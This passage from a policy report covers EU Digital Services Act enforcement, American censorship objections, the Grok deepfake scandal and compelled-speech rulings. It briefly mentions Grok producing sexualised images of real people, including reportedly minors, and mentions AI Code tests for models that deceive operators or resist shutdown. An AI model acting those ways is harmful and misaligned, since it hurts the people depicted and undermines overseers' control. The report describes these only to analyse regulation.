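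These cases give companies some of the guidance that the law's text lacks, though it comes too late for the first companies fined. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026), a law firm's note, concludes that platforms need robust evidence and meaningful metrics. Under the Commission's reading, which the courts have not yet confirmed, a risk assessment must be specific to the company's own service, take account of outside evidence and examine the product's design.

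The cases also don't establish that most platforms assess themselves badly, because the Commission chose whom to investigate, presumably where it already suspected a problem. Outsiders have had trouble checking the assessments. The European Ombudsman (2026) criticised the Commission for refusing to consider whether it could release a risk report by X. The Commission had claimed a general presumption against disclosure, although the DSA requires companies to publish these reports eventually. When a regulator keeps assessments private for longer, it is also harder to notice when the regulator is being lenient.

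### Why Chinese companies paid the risk fines

Both fines for poor risk management went to Chinese-owned companies, and Meta, the only American company with preliminary findings of that kind, has not received one. But TikTok, which is also Chinese-owned, has had several sets of preliminary findings and no fine. The pornography sites, whose providers are based in the EU, have also had preliminary findings and no fine.

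How long each case took is more informative. The figures below are rounded to the nearest month and run to 5 December 2026.

| Case | From opening to preliminary findings | From preliminary findings to fine |
|---|---|---|
| X, transparency | 7 months | 17 months |
| AliExpress, illegal goods | 15 months | 13 months |
| Temu, illegal goods | 9 months | 10 months |
| TikTok, addictive design | 24 months | No decision after 10 months |
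| Meta, children under 13 | 23 months | No decision after 7 months |
| Meta, addictive design | 26 months | No decision after 5 months |
| Meta, scam advertising | 31 months | Findings issued on 3 December |

The quickest fine, Temu's, came ten months after the preliminary findings. The oldest preliminary findings against Meta on risk are only seven months old, so a decision is not yet late by the Commission's standards. The long wait in Meta's case was between its opening and the preliminary findings, and TikTok waited about as long at that stage. So far, enforcement has differed between marketplaces and social networks at least as clearly as between Chinese and American companies.

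The order in which the cases opened partly explains this. X's case opened first, in December 2023, and produced the first fine. But Temu's case opened in October 2024, after the cases against TikTok and Meta in the table, and led to a fine before any of them did, perhaps partly because the Commission finished a narrow part of the case first and left the rest for later. The wider Temu investigation is still going on (Tar and Crofts, 2026, *Temu companies appealing €200m EU fine*).

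The more convincing explanation is that product-safety cases are easier to prove. A laboratory can show that a charger is dangerous, and product-safety law already defines what counts as dangerous. The addictive-design cases have no such test. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission thinks TikTok's endless feed of new videos can push users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them. To win, the Commission needs evidence about psychology and must show that TikTok's existing safeguards are too weak.

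This explanation has a limit, because a dangerous toy is not itself the breach and the Commission still had to make a discretionary judgement. Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* quotes an official who said the case was not about "100 or 200 illegal products" but about whether Temu could detect and prevent them. The test purchases gave the Commission a firm factual basis for its judgement about Temu's systems.

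Meta's scam-advertising case should help show whether ease of proof or company nationality better explains the pattern of enforcement. Scam advertisements, like dangerous chargers, are already illegal, and a regulator can count them. If ease of proof matters more, this case should move from preliminary findings to a decision faster than Meta's addictive-design case. If nationality matters more, both cases should move slowly.

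What about caution towards Washington? Some of the record fits it:

- The Commission opened no DSA case against an American company between May 2024 and January 2026. In that period it opened cases against Temu, TikTok and the four pornography sites.
- It has opened proceedings against all three of the big Chinese marketplaces, AliExpress, Temu and Shein, but not against Amazon, which has 181 million monthly users in the EU. Its last listed request to Amazon for information dates from July 2024.
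- After its preliminary findings, X waited 17 months for its fine, longer than either Chinese company did, even though its duties were clearer.
- The December 2023 case against X also covers its recommender systems. Nearly three years later, the Commission has issued no preliminary findings on that part.

The dates weaken the first two points. The gap in American cases began eight months before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. By the time he returned, the Commission had also chosen to pursue AliExpress and Temu but not Amazon. That choice may have been justified if the goods on Amazon are safer, but outsiders can't tell without similar test purchases there. The X fine may have been slow because it was the first decision of its kind, and the Commission had to settle basic questions such as how to calculate a fine and which companies in Musk's group should pay it.

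The unfinished part of the X case is harder to dismiss as evidence for the fragility argument. In one investigation of one company, the Commission finished the more technical charges and left open the one closest to public debate. That argument predicts this outcome, but a busy regulator that took the easier charges first would produce it too. Only a long further delay would distinguish the two explanations.

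The Commission is still pursuing American companies. It opened a new case against X in January 2026, a month after the State Department's visa restrictions, and has issued preliminary findings against Meta in April, July and December. But preliminary findings hurt a company much less than a fine does, so they show only limited willingness to confront the US government.

Leaving aside the pornography sites, four companies have received preliminary findings about their handling of risk: AliExpress, Temu, TikTok and Meta. Two of them have paid fines, and Meta, the only American company, is not one of the two. Choosing two of the four at random would leave out Meta half the time, so the pattern is weak evidence.

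Both fined companies are marketplaces, so their fines cannot separate the effect of nationality from that of the type of business. The three fines are also too different in kind to show whether the Commission sets lower amounts for American companies. The list leaves out any cases that officials considered but quietly dropped without opening. If Meta's under-13 case takes as long as AliExpress's did, a decision will come around the end of May 2027. If it takes as long as X's, the decision will come around the end of September. A longer delay would start to look like retreat, especially if the Commission had decided TikTok's cases in the meantime.

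### What happened after the decisions

X sued while also agreeing, on paper, to comply. Under the plan described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will improve searches of its advertising archive and publish more information about each advertisement. It will also process researchers' applications faster, give them free access to public data and stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from collecting it automatically.

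The Commission accepted this plan against the advice of the national regulators. Their joint board had found the proposed changes partly adequate, but judged X's audit arrangements, and so the plan as a whole, insufficient. In response, the Commission clarified several points that X must take into account. The board's disagreement is public, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the Commission was being lenient or taking a sensible way to get changes started. X has six months from July to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit, so the first real evidence of compliance should arrive in 2027.

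The Commission accepted Temu's plan more quickly, on 26 October. This was within the timetable, which gave Temu until 28 August to submit the plan, then gave the board and the Commission a month each, in turn, to respond. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports that the company promised stronger action. AliExpress had to propose its remedies by 20 October, and Foo reported for Reuters that the Commission would rule on them in December.

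The Next Web's *Brussels fines Temu €200M under the DSA for unsafe baby toys* puts the fine at about 0.4% of the group's revenue, one-fifteenth of the 6% maximum. For a company of that size, the order to change its systems may well cost more than the fine. If a company ignores a decision, the Commission can also impose penalties that accumulate until it complies.

Meta settled instead. Its commitments, described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, cover the tools with which users report illegal content and contest the removal of their own posts. Reporting had taken up to 20 clicks, according to the EU's technology chief, quoted in CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). Meta has four months to make the changes. These duties concern speech, but the Commission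 can enforce them without deciding which posts are good or bad. It has also presented the right to contest a removal as a protection for free expression.

The Commission has settled with non-American companies as well as American ones. It accepted commitments from TikTok on its advertising archive on the same day that it fined X. AliExpress also settled part of its case in June 2025, and any breach of its commitments would automatically breach the DSA, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. On the day it accepted those commitments, the Commission issued preliminary findings on AliExpress's handling of risk, and it fined the company 13 months later. Meta's position now looks very similar, because the Commission issued the findings on scam advertising three days after accepting Meta's commitments.

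The courts could still undo much of this enforcement. Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports that Musk, X and xAI Holdings each brought an action on 16 February 2026, and the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) announces a request to intervene in two of those actions. Temu's companies have also appealed. AliExpress has reportedly said it will appeal, arguing that its fine is disproportionate and ignores improvements it had already made.

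The X cases will test how far the Commission can go in interpreting transparency duties and in holding a whole corporate group responsible. Temu's appeal matters more for rules based on self-assessment. If the General Court decides that the Commission demanded more of Temu's risk assessment than the DSA requires, every pending case about risk will become harder for the Commission to win, including those against Meta. If the court upholds the fine, the Commission can use the same reasoning against American companies at much less legal risk to itself.

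### Grok and the ban on "nudification" tools

X has built Grok, an AI chatbot from Musk's company xAI, into its platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, users found that they could use Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among those affected. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

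xAI announced technical restrictions in January. They did not end the problem. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) relayed an investigation by the magazine Wired, which had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's own website. Instructions for getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. SpaceX, in documents for its stock-market listing, estimated Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million, nearly four times the DSA fine on X.

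On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* says the Commission is also examining whether X carried out and submitted a separate assessment before introducing the features that changed its risks. The Commission had issued no preliminary findings by early December. Ten months is not unusually long, since the preliminary findings against Temu took nine, but the harm in this case was already public and the images were plainly illegal.

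Vergnolle found that none of X's first three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok. In her analysis, each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a "related system" under the DSA, so X could not defend the omission by arguing that Grok is a separate product. The Commission has not yet ruled on the point, and her full study is forthcoming.

Another weakness of the reports was that X's measures to protect minors concentrated on checking users' ages and controlling children's access to the platform, although the victims of these images may never have used X. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item", because X considered its controls adequate. The rating therefore seems to describe the risk that remained after X's safeguards, so its accuracy depended on how well those safeguards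 worked. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

Temu identified a risk but used weak evidence to assess it. X left the product out of its assessment altogether. This is a more serious flaw in self-assessment, because a company can write a careful report that omits its most dangerous feature. Independent auditors may miss the omission if they accept the company's view of what the report should cover.

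The duty to assess a new feature before launch gives the Commission a fairly clear way to establish a breach. If X submitted no such assessment, the Commission needs to show only that Grok's image tools were part of X's service and likely to have a critical impact on the service's risks. That takes some judgement, but much less than deciding whether each of X's later safeguards was good enough.

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned "nudification" tools, which turn photographs of people into fake nudes. The DSA requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users, to foresee and reduce such misuse, whereas the ban applies to the tools themselves. The DSA duty would not cover a small app that only makes fake nudes, because it would never reach that threshold.

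A ban can also be easier to enforce. An official could test a suspected app with a photograph of a consenting adult, instead of reading years of risk reports and arguing about what they should have contained. If an app's makers advertise it as a way to undress people in photographs, the breach should be obvious.

General-purpose tools like Grok are harder to ban because people also use them for ordinary image editing. A ban limited to products sold for undressing people would be clear, but it might not cover Grok. A ban that also covered general-purpose tools without adequate safeguards would address more of the harm, but regulators would have to decide which safeguards are adequate, as they already do under the DSA.

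The ban also took effect about eleven months after the scandal over Grok's image tools, whereas X already had a duty to assess its risks when the scandal happened. Legislators usually ban a named product after it has hurt people, and that ban won't help with the next kind of misuse. An open-ended duty covers harms that nobody has listed yet, if the company looks for them and someone checks that it does.

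The ban is probably safer politically than the Grok investigation. Hardly anyone will defend fake nudes of children as free speech. The investigation should be easy to defend for the same reason, but the Commission tied it to the older inquiry into how X recommends posts, so X can more easily present the whole case as an attempt to control what people see.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it could have enforced the DSA. She is right that the DSA already covered the harm. But the investigation has gone ten months without preliminary findings, even though this is the case where the illegality is least in doubt. That delay is also a fair argument for a rule that takes less investigation to enforce.

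## American objections sorted by the kind of duty attacked

American officials have called the DSA a censorship law, unfair to American companies, and too expensive. A regulator would have to answer the censorship charge differently from the other two. If Washington objects mainly to rules about speech, a host regulator can lower the pressure by regulating only testing and security, but that won't help if Washington objects to foreign rules for American companies in general.

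A small set of statements allows a rough test: two staff reports from the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority, senior officials' reactions to the X fine, the Justice Department's decision in September 2026 to support X in court, and reactions to the child-safety and design cases. The staff reports matter most here because they go through the law duty by duty. *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025) is mainly about the DSA's text and how regulators explain it. *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) covers a decade of contacts between the Commission and platforms, and then the X fine.

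The table sorts the main objections. "Overreach" here means applying European law outside Europe, a charge that officials often make alongside the other three.

| Duty or rule | Type | Charge | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing risks to civic discourse | Discretionary, content-linked | Censorship | Companies must remove lawful posts to satisfy the regulator |
| Codes on hate speech and disinformation | Discretionary, content-linked | Censorship | The codes are voluntary in name only |
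| Priority for complaints from "trusted flaggers" | Closer to bright-line, content-linked | Censorship | Governments approve the flaggers and often fund them |
| Removal orders from national authorities | Closer to bright-line, content-linked | Censorship | The orders target political opinions |
| Threshold of 45 million users | Bright-line, technical | Discrimination | It catches American companies and spares European ones |
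| Verification badges | Discretionary, technical | Censorship, cost | The fine punishes X for innovating |
| Advertising archive | Mixed, technical | Censorship | The Commission added requirements that are not in the text |
| Researchers' access to data | Mixed, technical | Censorship, overreach | X must give American data to researchers anywhere |
| Liability of Musk and his other companies | Discretionary, technical | Overreach | The fine reaches people and companies that do not run X |

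Critics called every content-linked duty censorship, including the fairly clear ones, so precise drafting would not have protected them. But critics also made this objection to three technical duties.

The user threshold is the closest thing in the DSA to a bright-line rule, but the committee still attacked it. In its first report, the committee calls the number arbitrary and suggests that the EU chose it to catch American companies, which ran 13 of the first 17 designated platforms. It also states that Booking.com is the only designated European platform apart from pornography sites, which is wrong because the German retailer Zalando is also designated. The committee has a better point about Spotify, a Swedish company that stays below the threshold by counting only its podcast listeners, on the ground that its music service doesn't carry users' own content. Setting a clear number avoids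 an argument about speech but may start one about nationality, and the AI Act's compute threshold is open to the same complaint because American companies build most of the models above it.

### The case for calling the DSA censorship

The argument works even if no European official wants to silence anybody, because a company can lose more by keeping a post than by deleting it. Suppose a platform with a turnover of €10 billion carries a million posts a year on some disputed subject and earns one cent from each, for a total of €10,000. The maximum DSA fine is €600 million. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of that fine costs the platform €60,000 on average, so it does better by deleting all the posts, including the lawful ones. When the duty is vaguer, more lawful posts carry some risk of a fine.

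Large platforms mostly have one set of content rules for the whole world. The House Judiciary Committee argues that they have little choice, because separate rules for each country would be expensive, would require platforms to store every user's location, and would fail against anyone who disguises it. A platform that tightens its rules to satisfy EU regulators therefore tightens them for American users too.

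The committee's best evidence for this is an internal TikTok document from March 2024, obtained by subpoena, which describes changes to the company's worldwide guidelines as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act". The new rules covered "misinformation that undermines public trust" and "media presented out of context". Much of the speech in those categories is lawful in both Europe and America. TikTok itself therefore linked worldwide restrictions on lawful speech to the DSA, before anyone was asking it to testify about the law.

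Other evidence is weaker. According to the House Judiciary Committee, the Commission wrote an exercise for a workshop with platforms in May 2025 that labelled "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. That is a worrying example to give companies that are trying to work out what the regulator wants, but it was not an order. In its second report, the committee also says the Commission recommended "continuous review of [global] community guidelines", but the committee added the word "global" itself. Several examples are also older than the duties they are supposed to illustrate. The Commission questioned platforms about vaccine claims from 2020 to 2022, and French police asked X to remove a joke about immigration policy in June 2023, two months before the DSA applied to the largest platforms. Those requests show that European authorities press companies about lawful speech,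 but the DSA can't have caused them.

The most damaging episode came in August 2024, when Commissioner Thierry Breton sent Musk a public letter hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. Breton warned that "spillovers" into the EU could lead to measures under the DSA. The Commission said he had acted without approval, and he resigned the following month. The later fine did not concern the interview, but the DSA left Breton room to make the threat without a new rule or evidence of a breach.

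### The reply, and where it is weak

Defenders of the DSA answer that it does not give the Commission the power the committee describes. Jackson and Szóka (2026) report in *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision* that more than thirty experts on the law wrote to the committee in September 2025 to say that the DSA makes no speech unlawful and does not let the Commission punish lawful speech. The legal scholar Martin Husovec has similarly argued that the DSA does not let the Commission set new content rules. On this view, legislators decide which statements are illegal. The Commission may examine whether a platform's systems make a risk worse, such as by letting fake accounts push a story up the rankings, but it may not draw up its own list of forbidden opinions.

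The DSA's text mostly supports them. The phrases that the committee quotes most often, including "misleading or deceptive content" and "information which is not illegal", appear in the law's explanatory recitals but not in Article 34's list of risks. The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, claimed that platforms must have systematic processes for removing such content. EDMO's *US House Judiciary Chair Jim Jordan’s statement about DSA* reports that two European fact-checking organisations found this claim false. House Judiciary Democrats' *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* compares the duty to remove illegal content with American laws on child abuse images and copyright. The enforcement record also supports them, because none of the three fines so far punished a company for leaving lawful opinions online.

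The reply is weakest on informal pressure. Legal limits bind the Commission when it takes a decision that a company can appeal, but they do much less to restrain a letter, a workshop or a "voluntary" code. In one email published by the House Judiciary Committee, Google staff wrote that they "[didn't] really have a choice" about joining such initiatives. According to a Meta note of a 2024 meeting, the head of the Commission's DSA enforcement unit told platforms that they would need "equal or better" alternatives if they departed from the Commission's election guidelines. A cautious compliance department will treat such a guideline as a rule, even though it is not quite one.

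It is also hard to protect civic discourse without looking at what people are saying. A platform can lower the ranking of a misleading but lawful claim instead of deleting it. Lawyers would call that a change to a system, but the person whose post no longer reaches anyone may see it as no different from deletion.

Platforms must also assess the risk of removing too much, but that corrects the incentive in the example above only if over-removal is expensive. The Commission has made Meta promise to let users contest removals more easily, but it has not fined any platform for removing too much. Until it does, wrongly deleting a post remains cheaper for a platform than wrongly leaving one up.

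So the DSA does not order companies to remove lawful opinions, but it probably encourages some of them to do so. It is hard to know how often this happens, because the committee chose which subpoenaed documents to publish, and a platform that deletes a lawful post rarely records whether it did so for the Commission, for advertisers or because of its own views.

### The X fine as a test

Technical duties can draw the charge too. The X fine did, even though it concerned only badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data.

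US officials still attacked the Commission's decision on X as censorship. Secretary of State Marco Rubio responded that "the days of censoring Americans online are over", according to Axios' *Trump allies back Elon Musk's X* (2025). A day earlier, Vice President JD Vance had complained about rumours that the EU would fine X for "not engaging in censorship", as *Trump Administration Locks Arms with Musk's X Against EU Tech Enforcement* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports. The Commission had not yet published the decision, so Vance objected without having seen it, and no choice of wording can protect a rule from that kind of objection.

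Censorship was not the only charge, though, or even the most common. Seven senior American politicians and officials reacted to the fine within a week:

| Speaker | Censorship | Discrimination | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marco Rubio, Secretary of State | Yes | Yes | |
| JD Vance, Vice President | Yes | Yes | |
| Mike Lee, senator | Yes | | |
| Brendan Carr, communications regulator | | Yes | Yes |
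| Andrew Puzder, ambassador to the EU | | Yes | |
| Jamieson Greer, trade representative | | Yes | |
| Donald Trump, President | | | |

Carr complained that Europe was "taxing Americans to subsidize a continent". Puzder wondered whether the EU was trying to help European competitors, and Greer pointed to a promise of fair treatment in that summer's trade agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). Lee asked what consequences the EU should face when Americans were also paying for its defence. Trump, who was still waiting for a full briefing, made no specific charge but said, "I don't see how they can do that," according to Mehta's *Trump says EU going in 'bad direction' after X fine* (2025). None of the seven mentioned badges, archives or researchers in their quoted remarks.

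The House Judiciary Committee obtained, read and published the decision. Its second report discusses the three parts of the fine in turn, and Jackson and Szóka answer each one.

**Badges (€45 million).** The committee argues that everyone knew X had started selling its checkmarks, and mocks the Commission for citing a verified account in the name of Donald Duck. Jackson and Szóka reply that X kept the old design and the word "verified", and did not fully explain the change on a help page until July 2024. They think American regulators could have won the same case under ordinary rules against deceiving consumers.

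**Advertising archive (€35 million).** X let people search by some criteria and provided the results as a spreadsheet. The committee says the Commission had no clear basis in the text for demanding searches by all seven types of information. This is a fair complaint about the drafting but a less persuasive defence of X's archive. Users had to know an advertiser's account name before searching, and files repeated some entries as many as 57 times and became too large to open.

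**Data access for researchers (€40 million).** X generally refused projects that extended beyond the EU, and refused researchers based elsewhere. The committee calls the Commission's position a claim to American data. Jackson and Szóka answer that X had turned away Americans who wanted to study risks in Europe, and that the data consisted of public posts, which X sells. They concede that American data could in theory fall under the duty. A key passage was blacked out in the copy they read, so the question remains partly open.

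Almost all of this argument concerns vague drafting, costs and jurisdiction, and hardly any of it concerns what people may say on X. The committee argues separately that the case amounts to censorship. It reasons that the offences are so minor that the Commission must really have been punishing X for its policies on free speech. As evidence of this motive, it cites Breton, who told the company "you can run but you can't hide" when it left the disinformation code in 2023, and the Commission's wider investigation of how X moderates content.

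To argue that a rule is a pretext, critics need a believable hidden motive to point to. They had one with the DSA because the same officials enforce its rules on advertising archives and civic discourse, and had opened a single case against X covering both. Technical wording therefore gives a duty little protection when the same law also contains content-linked duties. It might give more in a law without them, though this can't be inferred from the X case.

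Clearer drafting would have helped in a more limited way. If the DSA had said that users must be able to search by all seven types of information, the committee would have lost one of its better points, but it could still have cited Breton's letters.

X is also an unusual test case, because some of Washington's support for it may be due to its owner, Elon Musk, rather than to objections to the duty. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping to elect Trump and other Republicans. Cook and Chan report that when the Justice Department backed X in September, it was stepping in for one of Musk's companies for the second time in three months. The first case was a lawsuit over gas turbines at a data centre in Mississippi, which had nothing to do with Europe or speech.

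A comparison within the committee's first report avoids that problem because both cases concern Meta. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case that partly concerned a missing tool for monitoring elections in real time. Providing such a tool sounds like a technical duty, but the committee summed up the charge as failing to censor enough election content. Two weeks later the Commission opened a case about the protection of minors on Facebook and Instagram, which the committee mentions neutrally alongside consumer-protection cases against other companies. This is only one comparison, and the committee also blames DSA enforcement as a whole for changing moderation worldwide, but it suggests that what a duty covers matters more than whether its wording is technical.

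### The American case in court

When the Justice Department applied to support X, Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach" against American companies outside its jurisdiction. The department raised two legal concerns. The first is how the Commission decides who "provides" a service and is therefore liable for it. The second is the corporate veil, the principle that a company's owners are not normally liable for what the company does. The Commission had fined several parties jointly and based the fine on the turnover of either X's holding company or everything Musk ultimately controls. In the department's view, this brought in Musk personally and American companies unconnected to X.

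The decision to argue about how European law treats American corporate groups, rather than about free speech, may reflect the forum more than a change of mind. A government must show an interest in the result to intervene at the EU's General Court, and the argument about corporate groups does that better. The department prepared the application with the State Department, whose head had called the fine censorship nine months earlier.

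For AI developers, the legal argument matters more than the slogan. It concerns who pays a fine and how much, so it would also apply to fines for late incident reports or weak cybersecurity. A regulator that removed every mention of speech from its rules would still face this objection whenever it fined a parent company. Several frontier models come from large corporate groups, such as Musk's, which contains xAI.

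The House committee that has been the main source of the censorship charge will soon change hands. After the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections of November 2026, Jordan will give up the chair to lead his party's new minority in the House. *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe's Digital Regulations?* (Jahangir and Jackson, 2026) names Jamie Raskin, a Democrat who has opposed the campaign, as the expected successor. Jordan will no longer be able to subpoena companies' emails, so there will probably be no third report like the first two. But the committee never controlled visas, lawsuits or most of trade policy. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher whom the committee had investigated, expects Europe to find friends in Congress but still clash with the White House, which she says "has a bigger stick".

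### Child safety and addictive design

The set contains no statement by a federal official that describes the Commission's findings against Meta over young children and addictive design as censorship. Those findings should have annoyed US officials as much as the X fine did, because they concern a larger American company and could lead to a much larger penalty. The lack of such statements is weak evidence, however, because both committee reports came out before the findings and officials may be waiting for a fine.

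American politics offers a better reason to expect restraint. In August 2026 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia over harm to children. The company agreed to default limits on teenagers' daily use, overnight restrictions and stronger age checks, subject to court approval (Jahangir, *What Meta's US Settlement on Child Safety Means for Europe*, 2026). It will pay up to $17 billion (The Brussels Times, *EU says Meta should step up teen protection following historic US fine*, 2026). The day after the settlement, a Commission spokesperson asked Meta to make the same commitments in Europe. A federal official who called that request foreign censorship would also be criticising terms that nearly every state's attorney general had accepted.

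Child-safety duties are not fully protected from American objections, because a complaint against the whole law covers them even if nobody mentions them. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July, eleven days after the Commission issued its findings on addictive design, American lawmakers urged Trump to open a trade investigation into the DSA and the EU's competition rules for large platforms.

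Grok is the harder counterexample, because even the response to its sexualised images of real people drew the charge of censorship. Musk called the outcry an "excuse for censorship", and House Republicans accused the Commission of "blaming Grok", according to Jahangir in *EU Decision Behind €120M Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers*. In its second report, the House Judiciary Committee listed a British threat to block X among its examples of censorship spreading from the EU, and cited a newspaper article about the Grok row. Either a duty's subject protects it less from attack when Musk owns the company, or it offers less protection in general than the Meta cases suggest. The Grok case is also the closest of these disputes to frontier AI, since it concerns what a model will produce.

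### The four risks in the AI Code

The same sorting shows which of the Code of Practice's four compulsory risks a critic could most easily describe as a speech rule.

| Risk | Example of a safeguard | Does it require judging opinions? | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Refusing detailed help with making a pathogen | No | Cost, obstacles to legitimate science |
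| Offensive cyber capability | Blocking help with attacks on real systems | No | Cost, obstacles to security work |
| Loss of control | Testing whether a model deceives its operators or resists shutdown | No | Cost, delay |
| Harmful manipulation | Limiting covert or deceptive influence on large groups | Often | Censorship |

The weapons and cyber safeguards restrict what a model will say, so a determined critic could call a refusal censorship. But the reason for refusing to explain how to enhance a virus does not depend on who asks or how they vote. Safeguards against loss of control have even less to do with speech, because they mostly involve testing a model's behaviour and limiting its access to other systems.

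Harmful manipulation is different because the harm is a change in what people believe or do. The Code covers models that strategically distort beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, and it mentions damage to democratic processes. Suppose a political campaign asks a model for 100,000 messages, each written to suit one voter. Messages that exaggerate, play on fears or leave out awkward facts fall between ordinary political persuasion and lying about the date of the election, and a developer has to decide which of them its model should write.

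A developer can neutrally measure how much a model changes people's views by asking for those views before and after a conversation and recording the size of the shift, whatever its direction. Safeguards are harder to keep neutral. If a model refuses to write messages against immigration more often than messages in favour of it, a congressional committee could publish both refusal rates as evidence of bias, and the criticism would be fair. Limits on deception about who is speaking, or on networks of fake people, would be easier for developers and regulators to defend because they apply to every cause alike.

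No one in this set of statements attacks the duties on weapons, cyber offence or loss of control as censorship. No one attacks the Code's manipulation duty by name either, but the House Judiciary Committee has come close. In its second report, the committee objects to the DSA's election guidelines, which ask platforms to reduce the reach of AI-generated disinformation, and to plans for labelling AI-generated content. In November 2025 it also subpoenaed OpenAI for its communications with foreign governments about content moderation. OpenAI was the tenth company in an investigation that had begun with social media. So far, American critics have made the censorship charge over AI when it involves political speech or, in Grok's case, Musk.

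Members of Congress have proposed duties that resemble the rest of the Code. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft by one Republican and one Democrat that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and would, for three years, stop states from regulating model development. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a separate bill that would require audits and transparency reports. These are only proposals, but they make it awkward to argue that a similar European duty attacks free speech.

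Rules that don't restrict speech can still draw other American objections. The White House's December 2025 National Security Strategy sets a goal that American technology and standards "drive the world forward", and lists AI first among the relevant fields. An official who shares that goal can object to a European cybersecurity duty simply because it makes an American company follow a foreign standard.

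There is also little evidence on the Code so far. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on models until August 2026, six months after the committee's second report, so American officials have had little to react to. A fine on an American developer other than xAI, for weak safeguards against biological or cyber misuse, would help show whether officials still complain of "censorship" when the subject is technical. A fine on xAI would be a much weaker test, because Washington might defend that company whichever duty it had breached.

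## Frontier AI rules inside the United States: courts, state laws and polls

The American officials who attack European technology rules mostly speak for the White House or for one party in Congress. Courts, state legislatures and voters also shape US rules for AI companies, and they often disagree with Washington. Three states have passed safety laws for frontier developers that resemble parts of the EU's AI Act. If those laws survive, a host regulator can argue that its rules require little more of American companies than they must already do at home, but Washington's objections will be stronger if American judges strike the laws down.

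### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak. A law that makes a company publish a report, even one about a product, regulates the company's speech, so the company can ask a court to block the law. Lawyers call speech that the government requires *compelled speech*.

The result usually depends on which of three tests the court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes them as follows.

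| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what a speaker says | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case | Commercial speech that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |

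Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, but most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer* review, so much of the argument in court is about which category the speech falls into. Commercial speech means advertising and similar offers to do business, but judges disagree about how much other product information it includes.

Courts also disagree about what makes a disclosure controversial. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to treat notices about abortion as uncontroversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have since blocked cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. That is a worrying precedent for frontier AI, where experts disagree about how likely most of the serious dangers are.

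### Two reporting duties that judges blocked

The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. In 2024 it blocked two California reporting requirements in preliminary rulings. The judges stopped enforcement because the challengers were likely to win, but they did not finally decide either case.

One duty came from a 2022 law on online services that children are likely to use. Companies had to write a report on each service answering eight questions, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content" and whether it used features to keep people online for longer. They then had to make a timed plan to reduce the risks before children could use the service, and give their reports to the state's attorney general on request. Most of these requirements resembled those of a DSA risk assessment.

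In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Smith (2024), writing for a three-judge panel, found that California's duty on companies to assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material online probably violated the First Amendment. A company can't estimate that risk without first deciding what is harmful. California's own example was a pupil who looks up eating disorders for a school project and then sees more on the subject. Somebody has to decide which of those pages would hurt the pupil and which would help. Because the company also had to reduce the risk, the judges thought the law made it a censor for the state.

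California pointed out that the reports were confidential. The judges replied that the First Amendment can apply even if only the government reads what a company must write. They applied strict scrutiny and found that the state had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer filters and teaching parents to use them.

The panel did not reject all risk assessments. Smith contrasted the children's reports with a privacy rule that makes companies count requests to delete or correct personal data. He wrote that a duty to measure and disclose certain other risks "might not create a problem". He also left open whether California could require a shorter assessment covering only addictive features and the collection of sensitive data.

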